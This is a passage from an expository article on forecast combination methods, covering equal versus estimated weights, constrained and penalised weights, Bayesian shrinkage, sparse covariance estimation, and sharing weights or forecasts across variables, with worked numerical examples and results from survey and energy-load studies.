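The loss formula helps explain why differences in accuracy are hard to detect. The difference in MSE between two combinations of the same forecasts depends on the squares of their distances from the best weights, so moderate differences in the weights produce small differences in accuracy. Frazier and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the standard test reliably finds a difference only if the gap in weights is large compared with $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the combined length of the fitting and test periods. Making the record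 16 times as long only halves this threshold.

In simulations where the true best weight was 0.25, the standard test of equal weights against estimated ones rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. A new test that allows for the two stages rejected equal weights more often. With a small departure from equal weights and 5,000 observations, it rejected them in 65 percent of samples, compared with 1 percent for the standard test.

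Their remedy for the loss of accuracy is to estimate the models' coefficients and the weights together. This can help in cases like the first row of the simulation table, where the true process multiplies each of the last two outcomes by 0.4. When the models are fitted separately, each multiplies one outcome by 2/3, so their average multiplies each outcome by only 1/3. If they were fitted together, each model could use 0.8. The plain average would then match the true process, and the error variance would fall from 1.032 to 1.

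Frazier and colleagues prove that, with enough data, joint estimation beats every two-stage combination, including the plain average, unless the two approaches lead to the same coefficients. They also applied joint estimation to forecasts of the distribution of daily S&P 500 returns, using two volatility models. On a score where higher is better, equal weights got 3.3481, separately estimated weights 3.3459 and joint estimation 3.3596. The difference between the first two was not significant, but joint estimation was clearly better than both.

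The proof concerns large samples, though. In the simulation with 28 past errors, estimating two free coefficients would raise the error by about 7 percent, more than twice the 3 percent by which joint estimation could reduce it compared with averaging the two known forecasts. Joint estimation also requires access to the models, which someone with only a survey of economists' forecasts does not have. The puzzle is just as common with survey forecasts.

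Low power can explain why studies find no significant difference between the average and estimated weights, but not why the average so often has the lower MSE. Explaining that requires noise, instability or some other disadvantage of estimating the weights.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can apply at once, and their effects add up, because they concern different parts of the same comparison. A large shared shock shrinks the relative gain from better weights, a short record makes the estimated weights noisy, and changes in the forecasts' relative accuracy change the best weights. The explanations differ in what they imply about the effect of record length and about how much the average should outperform estimated weights.

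If noise is the main problem, the average's advantage should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$ as the record grows. If relative accuracy keeps changing, much of the advantage should remain. Two studies of the same US survey allow a rough comparison. Elliott looked at 9,015 groups of three GDP forecasters with at least 15 forecasts in common, and averaging beat estimated weights in 64 percent of them. Elliott and Liao required more than 40 forecasts in common, and averaging did better in only about half of their 6,648 groups. Noise would produce this drop, but the studies also cover different years, and many of the groups share members.

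When errors are stable and independent, estimation noise cannot put the average ahead of estimated weights by much more than $(p-1)/T$. The average's lead in Elliott's test on year-ahead GDP forecasts exceeds this limit. With three forecasts, a lead of 12.7 percent would correspond to a $T$ of about 16 past errors, but the quarterly series in that test run for decades. Something other than ordinary noise must have hurt the estimated weights. One likely cause is persistence in the errors, because year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap. Another is changes in the methods' relative accuracy.

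Liu and Vasnev provide evidence that persistence matters. Combinations whose "optimal" weights had performed badly became competitive after correcting for it, which they say substantially mitigates the puzzle. But adding about half of the last error often materially improved the plain average too, so the harm from persistence is not limited to estimated weights.

A better estimator would also help, because it would reduce the noise in the estimated weights without changing how much the best weights could improve on the plain average. *The Simulacrum* attributes the difficulty of beating the plain average to errors in estimating the weights. It proposes estimating them with a neural network trained on simulated series that mix two families of models with known weights between 0 and 1. If noise is obscuring large gains, such an estimator should clearly beat the plain average on real series.

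## Constraining and shrinking the weights

Many methods lie between fully estimated weights, which are noisy, and equal weights, which ignore real differences between experts. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, write much of this family as a single problem:

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; w'\hat\Sigma w + \lambda\,\text{pen}(w).$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated error covariance matrix, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of weights that the combiner allows, $\text{pen}(w)$ is a penalty on weights that the combiner considers extreme, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With no penalty, allowing all weights that sum to one gives the variance-minimising weights, and allowing only equal weights gives the plain average.

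### Smaller sets of allowed weights

Suppose expert A has an error variance of 4, and B and C have 9 each. A's and B's errors have a covariance of 4.8, which is a correlation of 0.8, and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. The table shows the best weights in five sets if the combiner knows all this:

| Allowed weights | A | B | C | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that sum to one | 0.868 | −0.165 | 0.298 | 2.68 |
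| None below −0.1 | 0.798 | −0.100 | 0.302 | 2.69 |
| None below zero | 0.692 | 0 | 0.308 | 2.77 |
| Equal on a chosen subset | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Equal on all three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.51 |

Each set contains the one below it, so the variance cannot fall as you move down the table. With an estimated covariance matrix, the order can change, because estimation error affects the weights less when they are chosen from a smaller set. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for several ways of estimating weights, tighter constraints generally give the combined forecast more bias and less variance.

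**Non-negative weights.** Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2015) studied weights that sum to one and cannot be negative. The combined forecast then always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. These constraints would have ruled out Clemen and Winkler's combined growth forecast of −9.0 percent.

The rule often gives some experts a weight of exactly zero. In the table, B's error has a covariance of 3.32 with the error of the best combination of A and C, which is more than that combination's own variance of 2.77. Adding a little of B would therefore increase the variance.

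A ban on negative weights also acts as a correction to the covariance matrix. Zou and colleagues explain this with a 2003 result by Jagannathan and Ma: the non-negative weights equal the unrestricted weights for a matrix with some entries reduced. With only A and B, the change is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4.8 \\ 4.8 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 7.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unrestricted formula gives B a weight of −0.235 with the first matrix and zero with the second. If the covariance estimate of 4.8 was too high, banning negative weights corrects a mistake. If it was right, the ban raises the error variance slightly, from 3.81 to 4.

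Some forecasters set negative weights to zero and rescale the others, which is not the same as solving the restricted problem. In the three-expert example, this gives weights of 0.745 for A and 0.255 for C, with a variance of 2.80, compared with 2.77 for the restricted solution.

**Limited negative weights.** Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) allowed negative weights, but only down to a limit. Zou and colleagues report that Radchenko et al. showed that negative weights are likely when the forecasts are highly correlated. When forecasts are nearly identical, many of these negative weights are only noise. Suppose two forecasts both have an error variance of 4, so the best weights are one half each, and the weights are estimated from 20 past errors of each. If the errors are normal, the sum-to-one regression gives one of the forecasts a negative weight about half of the time at a correlation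 of 0.95, but only about 2 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.5.

A limit of zero removes these accidents, but it also removes the negative weights that help. In the table, a limit of −0.1 keeps more than four fifths of the possible gain from negative weights. However, the combiner has to choose the limit, and the best one depends on the experts. When experts are near-duplicates of similar accuracy, it is simpler to average them first and treat the average as one expert.

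**Equal weights on a subset.** Matsypura, Thompson and Vasnev (2018) searched for the group of experts whose plain average has the smallest estimated error variance. That variance is the average of all the entries in the group's part of the covariance matrix. For A and C it is (4 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.25.

With 34 experts there are about 17 billion possible groups, so the search requires integer programming, which can rule out many groups without checking each one. Matsypura and colleagues solved a separate problem for every group size. Thompson and colleagues found a way to search all sizes at once, which was sometimes ten times faster. But even with a faster search, some group would look better than the full panel by luck, even if all 34 experts were equally good and independent.

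### Penalties on the weights

A squared penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the estimated variance. Since $\sum w_i^2 = w'w$, the two terms merge:

$$w'\hat\Sigma w + \lambda w'w = w'(\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)w.$$

The penalty therefore adds $\lambda$ to every error variance on the diagonal and leaves the covariances alone. For the experts with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, the better expert's weight becomes $(6+\lambda)/(7+2\lambda)$:

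| $\lambda$ | Variances used in the formula | Weight on better expert | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 9 | 0.857 | 3.86 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 and 12.5 | 0.679 | 4.08 |
| 14 | 18 and 23 | 0.571 | 4.43 |
| No limit | – | 0.5 | 4.75 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach equality, because for any weights that sum to one

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i^2 = \frac{1}{p} + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{p}\Big)^2.$$

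When the weights must sum to one, penalising large weights is the same as penalising distance from the plain average. Without that condition, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero instead. The ridge regression that did so badly in Su and colleagues' tests does not impose that condition.

The penalty has the most effect where the data determine the weights least precisely. With two experts, it multiplies the weight's distance from one half by $D/(D+2\lambda)$, where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. At $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 0.78 if $D$ is 7, but only 0.17 if $D$ is 0.4, as it is for the near-duplicates above.

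A lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), which combines up to 90 methods of forecasting extreme financial losses, points out that this penalty has no effect on non-negative weights that sum to one, since their absolute values also sum to one. If negative weights are allowed, the absolute values add up to one plus twice the total size of the negative weights, so the penalty falls only on negative weights. With A and B alone, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 halves B's weight from −0.235 to −0.118, and a $\lambda$ of 0.8 or more brings it to zero.

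### How far to pull the weights

The gain from shrinkage depends on two costs: the increase in MSE from noise in the estimated weights, $a$, and the increase from using equal weights, $b$. If the combiner moves the estimated weights a share $k$ of the way to equality, the expected cost is

$$(1-k)^2 a + k^2 b.$$

The best share is $k = a/(a+b)$, which brings the cost down to $ab/(a+b)$. This is always less than both $a$ and $b$. For the experts with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, and normal errors:

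| Past errors | MSE, estimated weights | MSE, equal weights | Best share $k$ | MSE, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 0.46 | 4.27 |
| 20 | 4.07 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 4.03 |
| 60 | 3.92 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 3.92 |

Shrinkage helps most when estimated and equal weights are about equally good. With seven past errors, it lowers the MSE by 8 percent compared with the better of the two, but the reduction is only 1 percent with 20 errors. These reductions are upper limits, because the combiner does not know $a$ and $b$ and also has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage.

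### A test on the European survey

Thompson and colleagues tested several of these methods on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used 34 forecasters and six targets: growth, inflation and unemployment, each one and two years ahead. They mainly studied sharing information between targets, but they also report results with separate weights for each target. The table gives the ratio of each method's MSE to that of the plain average, averaged over the six targets, with the ratios for the best and worst targets in brackets.

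| Allowed weights | Squared penalty | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one | Fixed at 0.1 | 1.059 (0.272–2.354) | 1.046 (0.913–1.269) |
| Sum to one | Tuned | 0.843 (0.418–1.493) | 0.968 (0.833–1.025) |
| Non-negative | Fixed at 0.1 | 0.991 (0.878–1.159) | 1.006 (0.953–1.072) |
| Non-negative | Tuned | 1.004 (0.908–1.104) | 1.001 (0.969–1.072) |
| Equal on a subset | Fixed at 0.1 | 1.005 (0.861–1.223) | 1.012 (0.942–1.112) |

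Non-negative weights and equal weights on a subset were safe but hardly differed from the plain average. The only clear gain came from allowing negative weights and tuning the penalty, which lowered the MSE by 16 percent on average in 2017–2019. For one of the six targets, though, this MSE was 49 percent higher than the plain average's.

The tuning was mostly free of hindsight. Thompson and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out each past period in turn and checks how well weights estimated from the other periods would have forecast it. They note that this is valid only if the combined forecast's errors are uncorrelated. That is doubtful here, since year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap. They also selected forecasters by how often each had responded up to the end of 2019, so the panel choice used some information from the test years. The first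 test period has only twelve quarters, too few to establish a 16 percent gain.

### Dropping some experts and averaging the rest

Diebold and Shin (2019) combined selection with shrinkage. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes their central idea as pulling the weights towards the simple average rather than towards zero. In their two-step version, a lasso regression first decides which experts to keep, by minimising

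$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t - \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i f_{i,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{p}|w_i|.$$

This regression does not force the weights to sum to one, so the penalty affects positive weights too. The penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is. An expert gets a weight of exactly zero if adding weight to their forecast would improve the fit by less than it increases the penalty. A squared penalty barely grows when a weight moves slightly away from zero, so it rarely removes an expert.

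The next regression uses only the $k$ remaining experts and replaces the penalty with $\lambda_2\sum(w_i - 1/k)^2$. If $\lambda_2$ is very large, the result is the plain average of their forecasts. In the three-expert example, dropping B and moving the other two weights halfway to equality gives A a weight of 0.596 and C a weight of 0.404. The error variance is 2.89, compared with 2.77 for the best non-negative weights and 3.25 for the plain average of A and C.

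Diebold and Shin applied the method to growth forecasts from the European survey. When they chose the penalties with hindsight, the best solution dropped most of the forecasters and averaged the rest. This led them to simpler rules that average a small group of forecasters picked by past performance, with no penalty to tune. They reported that these rules beat the plain average. The similar subset weights that Thompson and colleagues tested did not beat it on average in 2017–2021, so the gain may depend on the period or on how the combiner picks the group.

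### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods shrink the estimates towards what the combiner believed before seeing the data. In Clemen and Winkler's model of jointly normal errors, the belief can concern the covariance matrix. With the standard prior for such a matrix, the inverse-Wishart distribution, the weights come from a mixture of the prior matrix $\Sigma_0$ and the estimated one:

$$\tilde\Sigma = \frac{\nu\Sigma_0 + T\hat\Sigma}{\nu + T}.$$

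The constant $\nu$ is the number of past errors the prior belief counts for. Suppose ten past errors give estimated variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3. Before seeing them, the combiner believed that both variances were 6.5, with the same covariance, and set $\nu = 10$. Averaging the prior and the estimates gives variances of 5.25 and 7.75, and the better expert's weight is 4.75/7 = 0.679. A squared penalty of 3.5 gives the same weight. But the prior's influence fades as the record grows, while the influence of a fixed penalty on the estimated variance does not. After 90 errors with the same estimates, the prior would pull the weight only a tenth of the way to equality.

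Diebold and Pauly (1990) applied the idea directly to regression weights. In its simplest form, the combination uses

$$\tilde w = w_0 + \frac{\hat w - w_0}{1+g},$$

where $\hat w$ contains the least-squares weights, $w_0$ the prior weights, which can be equal, and $g$ measures confidence in the prior. A $g$ of 1 moves the weights exactly halfway.

Su and colleagues tried Diebold and Pauly's method on the Walmart sales forecasts and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They also tried a 2020 method by Blanc and Setzer, which sets the amount of shrinkage by weighing bias against variance. They report that both did worse than the common-correlation rule but give no figures. That rule itself had mixed results on the US survey, so the comparison is discouraging for the two older methods.

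### Simpler covariance matrices

The common-correlation rule, which Soule and colleagues proposed in 2024, simplifies the covariance matrix instead of penalising the weights. With error standard deviations $v_i$ and the shared correlation $\rho$, the weights are proportional to

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\rho}{v_i^2} - \frac{\rho}{v_i}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{1}{v_j}.$$

For ten experts, the combiner estimates 11 numbers instead of 55. For two experts with standard deviations of 2 and 3 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.167 and 0.028, which rescale to weights of 6/7 and 1/7. The rule can still give inaccurate experts negative weights if $\rho$ is high.

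Lee and Seregina (2022), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, allow a richer pattern. They split the experts' errors into common factors and individual parts:

$$e_t = Bf_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Sigma = B\Sigma_f B' + \Sigma_\varepsilon.$$

A factor $f_t$ could be a recession that nobody foresaw, and $B$ contains each expert's sensitivity to it. They assume that most pairs of experts have no direct link between their individual parts $\varepsilon_t$, which means that most off-diagonal entries of the inverse of $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ are zero. If the errors are normally distributed, a zero means that two experts' individual errors are unrelated once the others' are known.

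The method first estimates and removes the factors, usually just one. It then estimates the inverse matrix with a lasso penalty on its off-diagonal entries, which sets many of them to zero. It then recombines the two parts and applies the usual variance-minimising formula. The method removes the factors first because a shared shock links every pair of experts, so the inverse of the full matrix has few zeros.

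Lee and Seregina tested the method on the European survey up to 2019, with 30 forecasters for growth, 50 for inflation and 43 for unemployment. The table gives the MSE relative to the plain average:

| Quarters used to estimate weights | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

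The gains for unemployment are large and statistically significant, but they do not seem to depend on sparse links. When Lee and Seregina replaced the sparse step with a standard shrinkage estimate of $\Sigma_\varepsilon$, the ratios for unemployment were almost the same, from 0.60 to 0.71. For growth, the sparse version was much better. Some simplification was essential, because a factor model that left the individual parts unrestricted did worse than the plain average in every case.

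Lee and Seregina chose the penalty from the training data alone, but they filled the gaps in the panel with a machine-learning method before the test, which may have let later forecasts affect earlier ones. A second version of the method allows the links between experts to change after the financial crisis. It did even better for inflation, with ratios of 0.53 to 0.63. However, they picked the break dates by looking at the series, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have done.

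### Using the current forecasts too

All the methods so far set the weights from past errors. Su and colleagues' 2026 method also looks at how far each new forecast lies from the others. One version chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i^2(f_i - \bar f)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p}(w_i - s_i)^2.$$

The first term penalises weight on forecasts far from the current average $\bar f$. The second pulls the weights towards prior weights $s_i$, which come from the common-correlation rule.

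Suppose three experts forecast 100, 102 and 110, with prior weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The prior weights alone give a combined forecast of 104.6. With a $\lambda$ of 20, the weights become 0.307, 0.460 and 0.233, and the combined forecast is 103.2. The third expert has the best record but loses weight because 110 is far from the average forecast of 104.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a mistake if the third expert knows something the others do not. Their derivation treats the current forecasts as independent draws around a common mean, so an outlying forecast looks like noise. The past record offers some protection, but only if $\lambda$ is large enough.

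The combination they tested averages six versions of the method. Its root mean squared error was 1.7 to 4.5 percent lower than with the prior weights alone for Walmart sales, and 4.5 to 6.2 percent lower for the three US economic variables. The current forecasts therefore added useful information to the past record. Su and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ only on earlier periods, although they selected the Walmart teams from the final leaderboard. The improvement over the plain average was largest for the current quarter's change in unemployment, at nearly 8 percent, but was only 0.3 percent for next quarter's inflation.

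### Choosing a method

The number of experts and the length of the record rule out many of the options. If the errors are normal and independent over time, unpenalised sum-to-one weights raise the MSE above its minimum by a fraction $(p-1)/(T-p)$ on average. When $p$ is large, this is well above the approximation $(p-1)/T$:

| Experts | 20 past errors | 40 past errors | 100 past errors | 400 past errors |
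|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 30 | No solution | 290% | 41% | 8% |

With three experts and 100 past errors from each, the combiner can estimate the full covariance matrix, and a penalty will make little difference. With ten experts and 40 errors each, the estimated matrix is too noisy to use unless the best weights are far better than equal ones. A tuned squared penalty, the common-correlation rule or inverse-MSE weights are more sensible choices. With 30 experts and 20 errors each, a squared penalty still produces a combined forecast, because $\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$ always has an inverse, but that forecast should be close to the plain average.

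Negative weights make sense only when the record is long and the combiner can tolerate an occasional forecast outside the experts' range. If one absurd forecast would do serious harm, banning negative weights is worth a small loss of accuracy. The tests on the European survey suggest that the ban alone is not enough to beat the plain average.

Most advanced combination methods also require a fixed panel of forecasters, as *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) notes. Surveys whose members join and leave are therefore largely limited to simpler rules, such as the plain average and inverse-MSE weights.

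Zou and colleagues propose using the data to choose the constraint. Their procedure randomly splits the past periods into three equal parts and uses them to find which set of allowed weights gives the shortest prediction interval, the range likely to contain the outcome. This is reasonable with hundreds of observations, but with 60 quarterly errors, each part has only 20. The random split also mixes earlier and later periods, which can hide changes in the experts' accuracy.

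If the record is too short for any tuning, the combiner can move the estimated weights halfway to equality. The expected excess MSE over the optimal weights is then $(a+b)/4$, which is lower than the excess from either estimated or equal weights unless one of those two excesses is more than three times the other. For the experts with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, the halfway rule gives an MSE of 4.27 with seven past errors, which matches the best mixture to two decimal places. With 20 past errors it gives 4.13, slightly worse than the 4.07 of the estimated weights but much better than the 4.75 of the plain average.

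## What it means for the weights to be local to one variable

Almost every rule described so far treats one variable at a time. A central bank combining its panel's growth forecasts looks only at how the panel did on growth, then starts afresh for inflation. This is local combination: the forecasts in the weighted sum and the past errors behind the weights all belong to the variable being forecast. The local combined forecast of variable $k$ is

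$$f_c^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i^{(k)} f_i^{(k)},$$

and the variance-minimising weights come from the usual formula, applied to $\Sigma^{(k)}$, the experts' error covariance matrix for that variable alone.

The opposite of local is global, but authors use "global" in two senses. In Thompson and colleagues' method, past errors on inflation help to set the weights on the growth forecasts, but the weighted sum for growth still contains only growth forecasts. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) also includes inflation forecasts in the sum for growth. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo took the words "local" and "global" from Thompson and colleagues, but Thompson and colleagues' method is local by Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's definition.

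### Two variables and two experts

Suppose experts A and B forecast growth and inflation. For growth, A's error variance is 4 and B's is 9, with a covariance of 3. For inflation, A's error variance is 2 and B's is 1, with a covariance of 0.5, so B is the better forecaster. The local weights on A are 6/7 for growth and 1/4 for inflation.

The simplest way to share errors is to use one set of weights for both variables. Adding the two covariance matrices gives variances of 6 and 10 and a covariance of 3.5, so A gets a weight of 6.5/9 = 0.722 for both variables. This raises the error variance from 3.86 to 3.98 for growth and from 0.875 to 1.32 for inflation. Neither variance could have fallen, because when the covariances are known, the local weights are already the best for combining each variable's own forecasts. Sharing errors can help only when the weights are estimated, by making them less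 noisy.

Sharing forecasts can help even when the combiner knows every covariance. Suppose A tends to be too high on growth and inflation at the same time, with a covariance of 1 between the two errors, and all the other covariances between growth errors and inflation errors are zero. Writing $f$ for the growth forecasts and $g$ for the inflation forecasts, the best combined forecast of growth is

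$$f_c = \tfrac{12}{13} f_A + \tfrac{1}{13} f_B - \tfrac{6}{13}(g_A - g_B).$$

The combination that also uses the inflation forecasts has an error variance of 45/13 = 3.46, which is 10 percent below the local minimum. If A forecasts growth of 2.6 percent and inflation of 3.3 percent, and B forecasts growth of 1.3 percent and inflation of 2.0 percent, the local combination gives growth of 2.4 percent and the one that uses inflation gives 1.9 percent. The gap arises because A's inflation forecast is well above B's, which suggests that it is too high, and A's growth forecast is then probably too high as well.

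### From separate weights to common ones

Thompson and colleagues call each forecasting problem a task. A task can be a different variable or the same variable at a different horizon. They choose the weights for all $m$ tasks together by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\,w^{(k)\prime}\hat\Sigma^{(k)}w^{(k)} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p}\big(w_i^{(k)}\big)^2 + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{p}\big(w_i^{(k)} - \bar w_i\big)^2\Big],$$

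where $\bar w_i$ is expert $i$'s average weight over the tasks. The constant $\lambda$ is the single-variable shrinkage penalty from the previous section. The constant $\gamma$ penalises differences between tasks. At $\gamma = 0$ each task has its own local weights, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit all the tasks end up with one common set.

With two experts, two tasks and no shrinkage, the last penalty is simply $\gamma$ times the squared difference between A's two weights. It multiplies that difference by $1/(1 + \gamma/D_1 + \gamma/D_2)$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the variances of the gap between the experts' forecasts in each task. In the example these are 7 for growth and 2 for inflation:

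| $\gamma$ | Weight on A, growth | Weight on A, inflation | Error variance, growth | Error variance, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.250 | 3.86 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.435 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.659 | 3.95 | 1.21 |
| No limit | 0.722 | 0.722 | 3.98 | 1.32 |

Inflation's weights move much further than growth's because growth has larger errors and dominates the total. To prevent this, Thompson and colleagues divide each task's part of the total by the lowest value that local weights can achieve for it. In the example, this would lower the common weight on A from 0.722 to 0.519. They can also group the tasks and share errors only within each group.

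Sharing weights between tasks helps only if their best weights are similar enough. Suppose two tasks both have the growth example's $V^*$ of 3.86 and $D$ of 7, with 20 past errors each and errors that are independent between tasks. If the best weights are identical, common weights are estimated from 40 errors instead of 20, and the MSE added by estimation noise falls from 5.6 to 2.6 percent of the minimum MSE. If the best weights on A differ by $d$, the common weight is off by $d/2$ in each task, which adds $d^2D/4$ to the error variance. The common weights are then better only if $d$ is below about 0.25. With 80 past errors each, the limit is about 0.12, because local weights are more reliable and sharing reduces estimation noise by less.

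### The simulation

Thompson and colleagues simulated 50 forecasters with 50 past errors each, for 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The forecasters' error standard deviations ranged from 1 to 3. The constant $\alpha$ set how closely a forecaster's accuracy on one task matched their accuracy on the others, from no relation at 0 to a perfect relation at 1. They tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ on separate data and measured accuracy on the first task only, which isolates the benefit of having the other tasks.

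The common weights became steadily more accurate as $\alpha$ rose, and were much better than local weights when the tasks were closely related. When the tasks were unrelated, the common weights could do worse than the local ones, and adding more unrelated tasks made them less accurate still. The intermediate weights did nearly as well as the common ones for identical tasks and avoided most of the loss in accuracy for unrelated ones. Weights that only had to sum to one gained the most from sharing. Non-negative weights and equal weights on a subset gained less, because their errors are more limited even without sharing.

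The effect of record length was consistent with what the two-task calculation suggests. With 25 past errors, common weights did no harm with 2 or 5 tasks, even when the tasks were unrelated. With 150 past errors, common weights were worse than local weights even at an $\alpha$ of 2/3. The tuned $\gamma$ also fell as the record grew, except when the tasks were perfectly related.

The simulation differs importantly from a real survey in how forecasters' errors are correlated. The correlation was 0.75 for neighbours in the list but fell with distance, to 0.06 for forecasters ten places apart. Correlations that low were rare in the US survey that Elliott examined. The simulation also drew each task's errors separately, so it tests whether one task's record can help to set another's weights, but not whether one task's forecasts can correct another's.

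### The European survey

The real-data test used the European survey from the previous section, with the same 34 forecasters and each of the six targets as a task. The table gives the MSE relative to that of the plain average, averaged over the tasks, with the lowest and highest task values in brackets. All six tasks share errors, $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.1, and cross-validation sets $\gamma$ for the intermediate weights.

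| Allowed weights and test period | Local | Intermediate | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one, 2017–2019 | 1.059 (0.272–2.354) | 0.856 (0.360–1.720) | 0.894 (0.592–1.669) |
| Non-negative, 2017–2019 | 0.991 (0.878–1.159) | 0.980 (0.867–1.183) | 1.001 (0.893–1.237) |
| Sum to one, 2020–2021 | 1.046 (0.913–1.269) | 0.995 (0.858–1.089) | 1.007 (0.959–1.078) |
| Non-negative, 2020–2021 | 1.006 (0.953–1.072) | 0.999 (0.947–1.042) | 0.931 (0.764–1.009) |

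In the top row, the local weights were 6 percent worse than the plain average in 2017–2019 and the intermediate weights were 14 percent better, but much of this gain was available without sharing errors. Averaging over six noisy covariance matrices makes the weights less extreme, and so does a well-chosen shrinkage penalty. With $\lambda$ tuned as well, the intermediate weights scored 0.800, only 5 percent better than the local weights' 0.843, and the common weights were worse than both at 0.877. In 2020–2021 the tuned local weights were slightly better than the others, at 0.968 against 0.973 for the intermediate weights and 0.997 for the common ones.

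The results also differed greatly between variables, which an overall score for the six tasks does not show. With $\lambda$ fixed, the intermediate weights' MSE in 2017–2019 was 0.36 times the plain average's for unemployment one year ahead and 0.45 times for two years ahead. For inflation, the ratios were 1.21 and 1.72, so anyone forecasting inflation would have done better with the plain average.

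The best amount of sharing differed just as much. With hindsight, the best $\gamma$ was the largest value tried for both inflation tasks, which practically means common weights, and the smallest for both unemployment tasks, which means local weights. Cross-validation could not find these values reliably, and the MSEs with its choices were on average about 6 percent higher than with the best $\gamma$. In an earlier comparison on 2015–2019, using common weights across variables at the same horizon improved the two-year growth and inflation forecasts by about 15 percent but made the two-year unemployment forecasts about 40 percent worse. Thompson and colleagues suggest that growth and inflation are hard to predict that far ahead, so including them may have added mostly noise to the unemployment weights.

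Restricting the sharing to variables at the same horizon gave the best figure in the 2017–2019 test, 0.774 with both penalties tuned, but a forecaster in 2016 would not have known to choose that grouping.

Sharing errors seems to work more reliably when the experts are statistical methods. Thompson and colleagues also combined nine standard methods on economic and financial series from the M4 competition: 70 quarterly, 30 monthly and 16 weekly. Sharing improved the forecasts at all three frequencies, most of all for the monthly series, and the common and intermediate weights were usually almost equally accurate. The plain average did poorly, apparently because it included a few bad methods that the estimated weights removed. A method that suits one quarterly economic series badly will often suit the next one badly too, but there is less reason to expect that an economist who is good at forecasting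 unemployment will also be good at forecasting inflation.

### Letting in forecasts of other variables

When a combination also uses forecasts of other variables, the weights on the variable's own forecasts must still sum to one, and the weights on the forecasts of each other variable must sum to zero. Lavancier and Rochet (2014) derive this rule in *A general procedure to combine estimators*, for the more general problem of estimating several unknown quantities at once. If the weights on the inflation forecasts summed to 0.1, the combined growth forecast would include a tenth of actual inflation. In the example above, those weights are −6/13 and +6/13, so the inflation forecasts affect the combined growth forecast only through the disagreement between A and B.

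A ban on negative weights makes this kind of sharing impossible, because non-negative weights that sum to zero must all be zero. Someone who bans negative weights can still share errors between variables, as the non-negative rows in the European table show.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2025), in *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, provide a direct test of sharing forecasts. Terna, the Italian electricity grid operator, publishes forecasts of demand for every quarter of an hour in seven zones. The second expert was deliberately crude: it forecast that demand would be the same as at that time the day before. They combined the two for every day of 2024, with weights based on the previous four weeks. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to Terna's own forecast:

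| Combination | North | Sardinia | All seven zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude forecast alone | 5.778 | 2.226 | 4.266 |
| Plain average | 3.075 | 1.294 | 2.289 |
| Local, inverse-MSE | 1.003 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| Local, full covariance | 1.001 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Forecasts from all zones | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.937 |

Local weights improved on Terna's forecast by about 1 percent, which is unsurprising because the crude forecast it was combined with has errors more than four times as large. Adding the forecasts for the other zones raised the improvement to about 6 percent. This may be because the crude forecast makes similar errors in every zone, for example on a Monday after a quiet Sunday. Comparing the gap between the two forecasts across zones would then cancel much of this shared error and show more clearly where Terna's forecast is wrong.

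The conditions were favourable because, with two experts and seven zones, each combined forecast has only seven free weights. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also shrank the covariance matrix and set part of it to zero, so the comparison with the local rules does not isolate the effect of the extra forecasts. Still, the gap between 0.99 and 0.94 is large for a method that added no new data source.

### When local weights are already the best

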